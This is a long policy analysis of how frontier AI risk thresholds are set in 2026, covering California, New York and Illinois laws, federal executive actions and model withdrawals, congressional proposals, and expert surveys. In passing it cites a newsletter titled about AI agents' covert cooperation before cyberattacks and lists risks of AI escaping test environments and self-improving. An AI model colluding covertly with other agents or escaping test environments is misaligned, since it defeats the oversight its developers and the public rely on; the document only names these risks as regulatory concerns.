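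OpenAI nevertheless wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with these laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a framework of that name as designed to align with the three state laws, and as a sign that the industry may be conforming to them. The state can fine a company for breaking its "frontier AI framework", but a company with one document for the law and another for its own use may argue that only the first is enforceable. That argument could put the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* outside the law, since both companies keep their legal documents separate.

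On 8 July, Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research, and the change shows how little the law restrains revision. If that threshold is part of its legal framework, SB 53 required Anthropic to publish the new wording and a justification by 7 August. Anthropic published the new policy, but a less open company could have applied the new wording in secret until that deadline.

Vague wording in a safety framework can help a company as much as formally changing the framework. Controlplane Labs' blog post *They asked for regulation* alleges that within six weeks a company cited ambiguous language in its own framework to avoid its own safety protocol. The post is polemical and thin evidence by itself, but the problem it describes is real, because the company that writes the framework is also the first to interpret it. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted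 it. They could treat an unclear framework the same way, but SB 53 doesn't instruct them to.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law than California's. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation cited it as an example of what SB 53 lacked. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's text. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final law has lower fines than the original proposal and no third-party audits or whistleblower protections. Maldonado adds that the March 2026 amendments dropped coverage of distilled models, which can be capable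 without using much computation.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of New York's audit requirement to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), the San Francisco Public Press reported that technology companies had also successfully lobbied to weaken California's bill. Legislators in both states considered a public standard for unacceptable risk, but neither state adopted one.

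New York's amended act still differs from California's law in small ways that may matter. The New York State Senate's text of the act requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles its thresholds, while California's law requires only a description. It also makes a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, responsible for implementing the law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the differences between the two laws "minor but meaningful" and consider the convergence more important.

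Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law repeats California's threshold clause word for word. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of every large frontier developer. The technology lobby fought the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
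|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who sets the capability threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

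Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states. The laws cover the same harms, and none specifies how much risk is acceptable.

### Can an auditor question the threshold?

The Illinois auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, and may have no financial interest in the company. The company pays for the audit, but it can't make the fee depend on the result. It must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. No one in California has a right to comparable access. The state has no systematic way to check compliance, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports,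 tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions.

However, the auditor assesses "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section requires a company to have a framework, describe how it defines its thresholds, and do what the framework promises. An auditor can report that the company skipped a test, released a model without the safeguards it had promised, or changed a threshold without publishing a reason. The law gives the auditor no place to say that a threshold is reckless, and even the auditor's recommendations are about ensuring compliance.

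One company in the outbreak example accepts 10 extra expected deaths a year, sets a low capability threshold to match, and misses one of its many promised tests. Another accepts 1,000 and keeps every promise, because it made few. Only the first company's audit records a deviation, so a reader who compared the two reports would trust the less careful company. Over time, such audits may encourage developers to promise less.

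An auditor can challenge a threshold indirectly. The same section forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if a company claims that its threshold keeps the danger low and its own data suggest otherwise, the auditor can report a breach. Vague wording, such as "meaningful" help, may also make a threshold impossible to audit, and an auditor who said so in the report would put public pressure on the company to be clearer. Neither method works against a threshold that is precise, honestly described and far too high.

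The Illinois law would let a company comply with a future federal standard instead of the state's, provided that the federal standard requires independent audits "of its assessment of catastrophic risks". Such an audit could examine the reasoning behind the company's threshold, including how it estimated the danger. Illinois doesn't use this wording in its own rule.

### "Trust but verify"

The California report, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, based its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify", which gave the states' approach its name. The fullest defence of that approach came a year after SB 53 became law, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer wrote with Cuéllar, Marta Ziosi and ten others. They argue that policymakers face an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may entrench rules that don't work and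 waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out because it trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Governments can then check the companies' claims and write better rules later.

John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), reaches a similar view from a free-market perspective. Bailey thinks mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and he values the laws for holding developers to their safety commitments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

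This defence is strong. Before 2026 a company could ignore its own framework without legal penalty. Now it risks a fine, and it has to explain any material change publicly. In September OpenAI applied its existing thresholds to Astra even though it was already rewriting them, which is what a law of this kind is supposed to ensure. Bailey's point about speed applies much more to tests than to decisions about how much risk to accept. All three states wrote a figure of 50 people into law without worrying that the next model would make it obsolete, and a limit on probability would last just as well.

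SB 53 does less to "verify" than the slogan suggests. The California report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", using the tobacco industry as its example of companies that distort public understanding, and called for independent verification. SB 53 left that out, so developers only have to describe how they use third parties. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough". Singer and his co-authors accept that California should go further. They want it to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

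OpenAI is more satisfied with these laws. *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* credits the three states with having "built democratic oversight into frontier AI deployment". That is true of the list of harms and of the duty to keep promises. But the three legislatures let each company choose how much risk to accept and gave that choice legal force. A company can now describe its threshold as compliant with state law although no official has ever judged whether it is safe enough. This is the most damaging criticism of the approach, because people can easily mistake legal compliance for public approval.

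The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to American securities law, which makes companies disclose facts about their shares and leaves buyers to judge them. The comparison explains the act's design but also shows its main fault, which is that disclosure doesn't let most people avoid the risk. An investor who reads about a risk can decline to buy, and risks only their own money if they buy. Someone who reads that an AI company tolerates a high risk of an outbreak can refuse to use its model and still die of the disease. Disclosure protects people who can act on it, who in this case are mostly legislators and rival companies.

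Legislators may still act, and Singer and his co-authors see SB 53 as a source of evidence for later laws. Judged by that aim, it collects too little of the evidence that matters most. The ten topics that a framework must cover don't include how much risk the company accepts after safeguards or how it chose that amount, and SaferAI's assessment suggests that companies won't volunteer the explanation. A legislature that wanted to set a public limit in 2028 could read every framework filed in three states and still not know what limits the companies had been using.

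Officials could partly fix this without a new law. Singer and his co-authors list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53. New York's text is better suited to this fix because it requires detail. A company can hardly describe "in detail" how it defines a biological threshold without saying how many deaths it thought the threshold would prevent and how many it was prepared to accept.

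## The US federal government in 2026: intervention first, published criteria later or not at all

No official in California, New York or Illinois decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. Federal officials did so in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days. The federal government answers to voters, unlike developers, and has legal authority to restrict what companies sell, but it still has not published the standard it uses to judge frontier models.

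### The June executive order

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. By May 2026, his White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic had by then withheld Mythos, a model that could find software security flaws extremely quickly, from public use.

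In May, Trump postponed the signing ceremony for an executive order on AI oversight. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* reports that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to hold back American companies competing with China. A draft had asked companies to let the government see a model up to 90 days before release, while industry insiders wanted about two weeks. A Washington Post report, reprinted in Jewish World Review, says Trump settled on a compromise with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The period was cut to up to 30 days, and the rest of the order stayed largely the same. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that he signed it on 2 June, less than two weeks after the postponement.

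The 30-day period looks like the result of bargaining rather than an estimate of how long a proper test takes. It happens to be close to the 20 business days that the EU's Code suggests evaluators need for most risks.

The order is public, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises it. The order calls for a classified benchmarking process that companies may use to measure their models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The results determine which models are "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can join a voluntary framework that gives the government and its trusted partners early access, so that they can strengthen their defences before general release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licences or clearance before release.

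A benchmark that singles out models by ability and triggers early government access is a capability threshold, although the White House doesn't use the term. It seems to be the first that the federal government has committed to writing for frontier models. It covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Early access suits this harm fairly well, because software makers can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, and a month's head start is valuable to them. Officials also don't have to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the model goes on sale at the end of the month whatever they find.

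PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the new review with the Biden-era requirement, which was very similar but mandatory. Biden's order used a published compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a crude measure. The 2026 order instead uses a measure of what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger but is kept secret.

### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

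Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), recounts these events and concludes that they amount to a licensing system in practice.

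The criterion can't have come from the voluntary framework, which didn't yet exist. On 29 July, four weeks after Anthropic's models returned, Hess (2026) still described the framework as nearly final in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. She wrote that it remained unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the arrangement was really voluntary.

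Export controls are also an odd tool for this purpose. They exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, so officials can use them without showing that a product is dangerous to the public at home. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts these decisions from the usual duty to consult the public on new rules and from most court review. A department that relies on it can act quickly and without first stating a threshold.

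The withdrawal may have been wise, since 19 days might have prevented serious attacks if the models could find flaws faster than anyone could repair them. But the dates alone don't show why it ended. If Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, the next developer should build better ones before launch. If defenders used the time to repair their systems, the next developer should expect a delay whatever it builds. If officials decided that they had overestimated the danger, it doesn't need to do anything.

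OpenAI's case is harder still to assess, because a request leaves even less of a record than an order. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it was unlikely to after seeing a rival lose two products.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced its finished framework in August but decided not to release it publicly, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Because the June order had told officials to write the framework in collaboration with AI developers, the companies probably know much more about it than the public does.

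Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, and the scores would mean little. A detailed list of the attacks that worry the intelligence agencies would also help attackers.

These reasons for secrecy apply only to the test, which is one of the six decisions. An official could publish which harms the framework covers, what a model must be able to do to qualify, who decides and what happens next without revealing any test questions. An attacker would learn nothing new from a criterion such as "able to break into a well-defended company network without human help", or from a statement of how much risk the government accepts. Keeping the level of danger secret mainly spares officials from having to defend the level they chose.

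### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

By September the government had changed its approach again. On the 29th, after a meeting at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which much of the press called the accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four points. The companies promise controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how far the models behave as their developers intend), enough authority for the staff who must stop models breaking into other systems, outside evaluations, and a board-level committee, independent of management, to review progress. Amazon and Microsoft, which have both published thresholds, did not sign.

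None of the reported terms sets a capability level or an acceptable amount of risk. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says, in summary, that the terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The government did not write them alone. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the companies' leaders had drafted a list of principles. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other, but it has no enforcement mechanism.

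The president said he was leaving the work to the companies because the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models". But his own administration had judged three models that summer and held them back, including two that the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw. Either the department examined those two first, in which case outsiders can examine such models, or it forced their withdrawal without examining them, which would be worse.

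A coalition of advocacy groups had anticipated the weakness of such a pact two weeks earlier. ARI's letter to the Senate called the companies' recent voluntary commitments a step forward but said that they would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, came closer to the legitimacy objection when he said that Americans bear the costs of the developers' unsafe decisions. He wants legal liability and regulation instead.

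Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, though one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). That is a reasonable view of the audits and board committees, which the companies might not have adopted together without White House pressure. Zuckerberg also presented the agreement as a start.

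### The 31 December deadline

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting between the six companies and its Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments, which remain voluntary. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

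Under this timetable, the auditors arrive up to a month before the standards they are to audit. The standards are also "internal", so each company will write its own. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. In the outbreak example, a company that accepted 10 extra expected deaths a year and one that accepted 1,000 could both meet every deadline. Illinois, by contrast, makes yearly audits compulsory and requires companies to publish the reports.

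| Step in 2026 | Criterion | Who wrote it | Could the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | A benchmark of cyber abilities | Federal officials | The order, but not the benchmark |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 12 June to 1 July | None published beforehand | Commerce Department | No |
| Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | None published beforehand | Officials, by request | No |
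| Review framework, August | The framework itself | White House, with developers | No |
| Joint Commitment, 29 September | General principles, with no capability level | Company leaders and the White House | Yes |
| Deadlines of 3 December | "Minimum internal standards", due on 31 January | Each company | The dates, but the standards are still to come |

The government disclosed the most about its least demanding measures. Outsiders could not read the criteria for the measures with real force, the withdrawal and the requested limit.

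### Authority without reasons

The federal government has a much better claim than any developer to decide how much risk people, or at least Americans, must bear. Voters chose the president, Congress passed the export-control law, and the department that applied it is accountable to both. But that authority alone does not make the June withdrawal a model of how to set a threshold.

It falls short because accountability depends on knowing the reasons for a decision. A voter who wants to reward or punish the administration for its handling of frontier AI needs to know whether it held back two dangerous models or two harmless ones. In the worked example, readers who saw only a threshold couldn't work out the reasoning behind it, and in June the public didn't see a threshold at all.

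When the government doesn't give its reasons, nobody can check whether it treats companies alike, either. In its summary of the June order, the White House said that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Ten days later one company lost its best products for nearly three weeks, while another afterwards only had to limit its launch. There may have been good technical grounds for the difference, but without a published criterion officials can't prove that there were, and unfair treatment would be hard to detect.

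Demanding full reasons before every intervention would be too strict. Police close a bridge first and explain afterwards, and a model that can attack computer networks may call for the same speed. Urgency excuses the government's silence on 12 June. By November, though, Anthropic had been selling the models again for four months, and urgency no longer excused the government's continuing refusal to give reasons.

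The government's failure to publish criteria also doesn't give developers back the right to set thresholds. Companies publish more about their thresholds than the government does, but publishing a decision doesn't give them the right to make it. In 2026 the companies came closer to meeting the requirement of openness, and the government came closer on the separate requirement of authority.

### Proposals in Congress

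Congress could pass a law telling an agency to set thresholds in public. By mid-September members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But the president opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus "elusive".

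The draft bill with the most powerful backers comes from Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They hadn't published a text when Stan (2026) described it in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relying on a Reuters report that cited unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators still disagreed on how much power the government should have and who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

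The right of appeal could matter because American courts ordinarily set aside an agency's decision if the agency can't give a reasoned explanation for it. An agency that expected a challenge would therefore have to write down why a model was unsafe, which the Commerce Department didn't have to do in June. But a duty to aim at preventing catastrophe doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. If Congress left it at that, the first judge to hear a case would have to decide, as a California judge might have done under SB 1047.

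Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would set more of the rules in advance. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) sets out six principles. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, would work with other agencies to write and regularly update "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based" rules. These would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of human control, AI that improves itself, and agents that escape from test environments. No covered model should go on sale until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards.

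This would give auditors a much larger role than the White House deadlines or the Illinois law do. They would apply a standard that a public agency had written and published, and a failed audit would stop the release. The principles do not specify who would choose and pay the auditors. They also leave NIST to decide what counts as acceptable, unless "risk-based" means that Congress would set the tolerance first. NIST specializes in measurement, so it is well suited to define how to measure a capability, but that expertise does not qualify it to decide whether the tolerance should be 10 or 1,000 extra deaths.

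Londoño, who welcomed the accord, objects to Cantwell's plan for a different reason. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft would also override state laws, while the coalition behind the September letter wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. Overriding the states is easier to justify if the federal standard settles something they left open, such as how much risk is acceptable. If the federal duty were as vague as the state ones, overriding state laws would only reduce the number of officials who could improve on it.

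*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned paper from November 2026, comes closest to a public capability threshold. It objects that "companies are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous" and proposes that the government define the hazard instead. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together set a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own required safeguards. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

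The paper borrows the idea from the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The department categorizes nuclear facilities by how far the damage could spread if their material escaped, without counting safety equipment. The AI equivalent would be to grade a model by what it could do with its safeguards removed, which is how companies already test for dangerous abilities. A developer would then look up the protections for that grade instead of deciding for itself what "sufficiently minimizes" the risk.

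Federal examiners would work inside the companies with full access to facilities and models, as bank supervisors do in banks. They would check whether each model's safeguards matched its level. This answers the two complaints about the evaluators Anthropic has let in, because the examiners would have public employers and a public rulebook. The paper doesn't say whether an examiner could stop a release. It provides for civil liability if a company knowingly hides serious risks, but that provision is in its rules on AI for the armed forces.

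The scale also contains an unstated risk tolerance. When a government decides which safeguards a model at a given level needs, it accepts whatever risk remains once they are in place. The agencies could avoid the companies' mistake by publishing their estimate of that remaining risk beside each level. Several agencies are also in a hurry to use the models, so they aren't disinterested judges of what is safe enough. The paper notes that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work.

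Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Congress itself would thus set both the tolerance, which is zero, and the consequence. Someone would still have to decide when a model becomes superintelligent, and the word is becoming less useful for drawing that line. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence".

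### What the companies' leaders propose

The heads of the three leading developers want more from the government than the accord contains. Over five weeks in June and July, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing of models before release, and a single US-led body to set standards, certify that developers meet them and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power Washington should have, with Amodei wanting a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release.

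His November essay sets out what Amodei calls an early outline of legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators a place inside the company. The law would also control the pace of frontier development and limit the speed of AI research to stop full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one with no human needed. The limit on research speed would be a new kind of threshold, because it would govern how fast a company's research may go as well as what a finished model can do. Amodei rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Anthropic says it has begun to follow the outline voluntarily.

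OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes fewer blocking powers. It calls for common transparency rules and stronger public institutions that evaluate models before deployment. For pacing, it combines collective action among the companies with government measures that change their incentives and help with monitoring. Public evaluators could find that a model was dangerous under this plan, but the document's outline doesn't give them the power to keep it off the market.

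| Proposal | Who would set the standard | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Not settled | The government, subject to appeal in federal court |
| Cantwell's principles | NIST, with other agencies | An independent auditor, by refusing to confirm compliance |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies together | Not stated, though examiners would enforce the safeguards |
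| Sanders bill | Congress, for superintelligence | Congress, by a permanent ban |
| Altman's and Hassabis's July plans | A single body led by the United States | The same body could restrict access |
| Amodei's plans | A qualified federal agency | The government, including during training |

Every proposal here except the draft, whose authors were still arguing, would take the final decision on at least some models away from the company that built them, including the plans written by the companies' own leaders. This weakens the claim that only the industry's enemies want government standards, though large developers may also expect to cope with a federal agency better than smaller rivals would.

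### The case against government authorship

Critics of letting the government set thresholds can cite 2026 as evidence. Within 20 months federal policy went from a mandatory reporting rule to none, then to a voluntary review, a forced withdrawal, and finally a pact under which companies police one another. The president's view changed between June and September, although models had not become safer. He had earlier delayed the order over competition with China and cut the review period after industry lobbying. Such an office could set a strict threshold for a company out of favour and a loose one for its rival, or loosen thresholds for everyone before an election.

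This is the most serious objection, and it counts most heavily against thresholds that officials set case by case and in private. A published standard is harder to bend, because a company that meets it can point to the text when an official objects. Having the threshold set by an agency whose leaders serve fixed terms, or by a statute that only Congress can amend, would reduce the White House's influence over it. The decision would still be political, because it concerns how much risk the public should bear. The aim is to make it openly and for everyone at once.

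Congress has also been slow to agree on a rule, although the Commerce Department acted ten days after the executive order. Johnson said in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in a House AI task force's report, and Cruz cancelled a committee session on his bill before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. Even the scale proposed in the November paper would take six months to produce, and several new models will probably appear in that time. But Congress would need to agree on a limit on expected deaths only once.

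The last objection is that officials don't understand the technology, which was Trump's reason for trusting the companies. Few people in the federal government have trained a frontier model, and those who have can earn far more elsewhere. An agency that misunderstood the models might block a harmless one, or the company's better-informed staff might persuade it to pass a dangerous one. Yet outsiders can learn a great deal when a company gives them access, as METR's evaluators did at Anthropic within weeks of the president's remark. The Commerce Department also has its own AI safety researchers. There may be too few of them, but Congress controls the budgets and salaries needed to hire more.

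## Expert surveys and panels on where thresholds should lie

An agency with too few specialists can consult outside experts, and some researchers think an expert panel should set the thresholds itself. Panel members usually know more about AI than legislators do and, unlike developers, need not have a financial interest in the outcome. Since 2024, researchers have surveyed experts about thresholds, the OECD has convened experts to discuss them, and groups of scientists have proposed their own limits.

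### The survey of 166 experts

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported the first expert survey on the subject. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published it in August 2025. Jonas Schuett had co-written the 2024 paper on risk thresholds with Koessler and Anderljung, and several of the survey's authors worked for the OECD.

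Invitations to the survey went to 379 people. Of these, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, who come from government, business, academia and civil society. The other 111 were AI researchers outside the network, mostly at universities but also at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The survey ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024. After three deadline extensions, 166 people (43.8 per cent) had taken part, and 116 of them completed the survey.

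Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds (1.54). They supported capability thresholds (1.13) and risk thresholds (1.07), but only weakly supported compute thresholds (0.28), the subject on which they disagreed most.

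The experts were also divided on whether a company should pause development based on a capability threshold (0.50). Support rose to 0.83 when the statement included the condition that the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

Respondents agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and that this level should differ by type of harm (1.22). They were much less sure how to set it. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other dangerous industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59, while using the risks people accept in everyday life scored −0.02. Fischhoff et al. had earlier found that much the same methods involve value judgements. No question asked respondents how many deaths would be unacceptable.

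### Who should set thresholds, according to the experts

| Proposed author of the thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A panel of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds received the lowest score in the survey. The second-lowest score went to a statement proposing an arrangement much like the one Schuett and his co-authors recommended in 2024, in which companies set limits until regulators take over. The word "solely" in that statement may explain part of the opposition, since the 2024 paper didn't ask companies to exclude others in the meantime.

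Support for stakeholder panels is harder to interpret. The statement described panels of governments, AI companies, academics, civil society and affected people, but did not specify who would choose the members, how they would settle disagreements, or whether their decisions would bind anyone. People with quite different views on those questions could all agree with it. The statement about governments and companies gave a more definite example, in which governments set outer limits and companies set individual thresholds within them. The experts as a group neither supported nor opposed that statement.

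Respondents also rated which groups should be consulted by whoever sets a threshold. Academic and research institutions scored highest (1.43), followed by civil society organisations (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). The public scored lowest (0.66). Academics were the largest group of respondents, so respondents were partly recommending themselves, a milder form of the conflict of interest they worried about in companies.

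Some respondents said that the public, including the people most at risk, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask residents to design a virology test, but it doesn't justify excluding them from a decision about how many extra deaths are acceptable, which is the kind of question a citizens' assembly might answer.

### What the sample can and cannot show

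The survey is good evidence that, even before any American state had passed a law on frontier models, specialists who advise governments on AI didn't want developers to write thresholds alone. The gap between −1.43 and 1.08 is too wide for a few unusual respondents to explain.

The survey by Schuett and colleagues is limited evidence about experts in general. More than half of those invited didn't take part, and those who did may have cared more about thresholds, or had a higher opinion of them, than those who didn't. Two-thirds of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. They also acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which some respondents questioned in the comment boxes.

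Employees of private companies made up about a fifth of those who gave their sector. They agreed less than everyone else that a company should tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (an average of 0.5, against 1.33). They were slightly against deriving capability thresholds from a tolerated level of risk (−0.08), while the others were in favour (0.70). But the company averages are all exact twelfths, which suggests that they come from only 12 employees.

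The OECD ran a public consultation alongside the survey, from 26 July to 1 October 2024. Participants had to sign in to a website and answer six open questions, and 45 did so. They included Yoshua Bengio and Sara Hooker, a researcher who had criticised compute thresholds. The App Association, which represents small technology companies and wrote *Comments of ACT* (2024), also responded. Twelve participants stressed the need for expert assessment, and eight stressed the need for public consultation. Although the consultation was open to the public, answers from 45 self-selected participants can't show what the public thinks.

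### The OECD and the warning from Paris

The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* described thresholds as a mixture of technical factors, such as error rates, and human values, such as social or legal norms. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures discussed the early survey results in November 2024. According to the OECD (2025), some members wanted to separate risk tolerance, which they considered normative, from the level of risk, which researchers can assess empirically. Others asked when a threshold is the right tool. They suggested that a speed limit makes sense if danger rises sharply above a certain speed, but that not every risk behaves this way.

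More than 50 experts spent five years developing the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with humans on nine abilities, from language to manipulating objects. The OECD intended them to help policymakers understand AI's effects on education, work and public life. The indicators could provide a common vocabulary for capabilities, but comparing a model with a human doesn't show when the model becomes dangerous.

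At the Paris summit in February 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together people from the nuclear and aviation industries, the Frontier Model Forum, Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI and the EU's AI Office. Because data on AI incidents are scarce, participants warned against expecting limits as precise as aviation's one failure in a billion flight-hours.

Choosing the units for an AI limit is another obstacle. An aircraft maker can count flight-hours and test parts until they fail, but nobody has settled whether an AI limit should apply per model, per user or per year. AI safety systems also face attackers who look for ways around them, a risk that faulty parts don't pose.

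Survey respondents gave some support to basing AI risk thresholds on those of other industries, but agreed more strongly (0.82) that such thresholds might not apply to AI. Both answers make sense if regulators follow other industries' practice of publishing thresholds without necessarily using the same numbers. A public body can publish a limit and its reasons, as aviation regulators do, without adopting aviation's one-in-a-billion figure for an outbreak.

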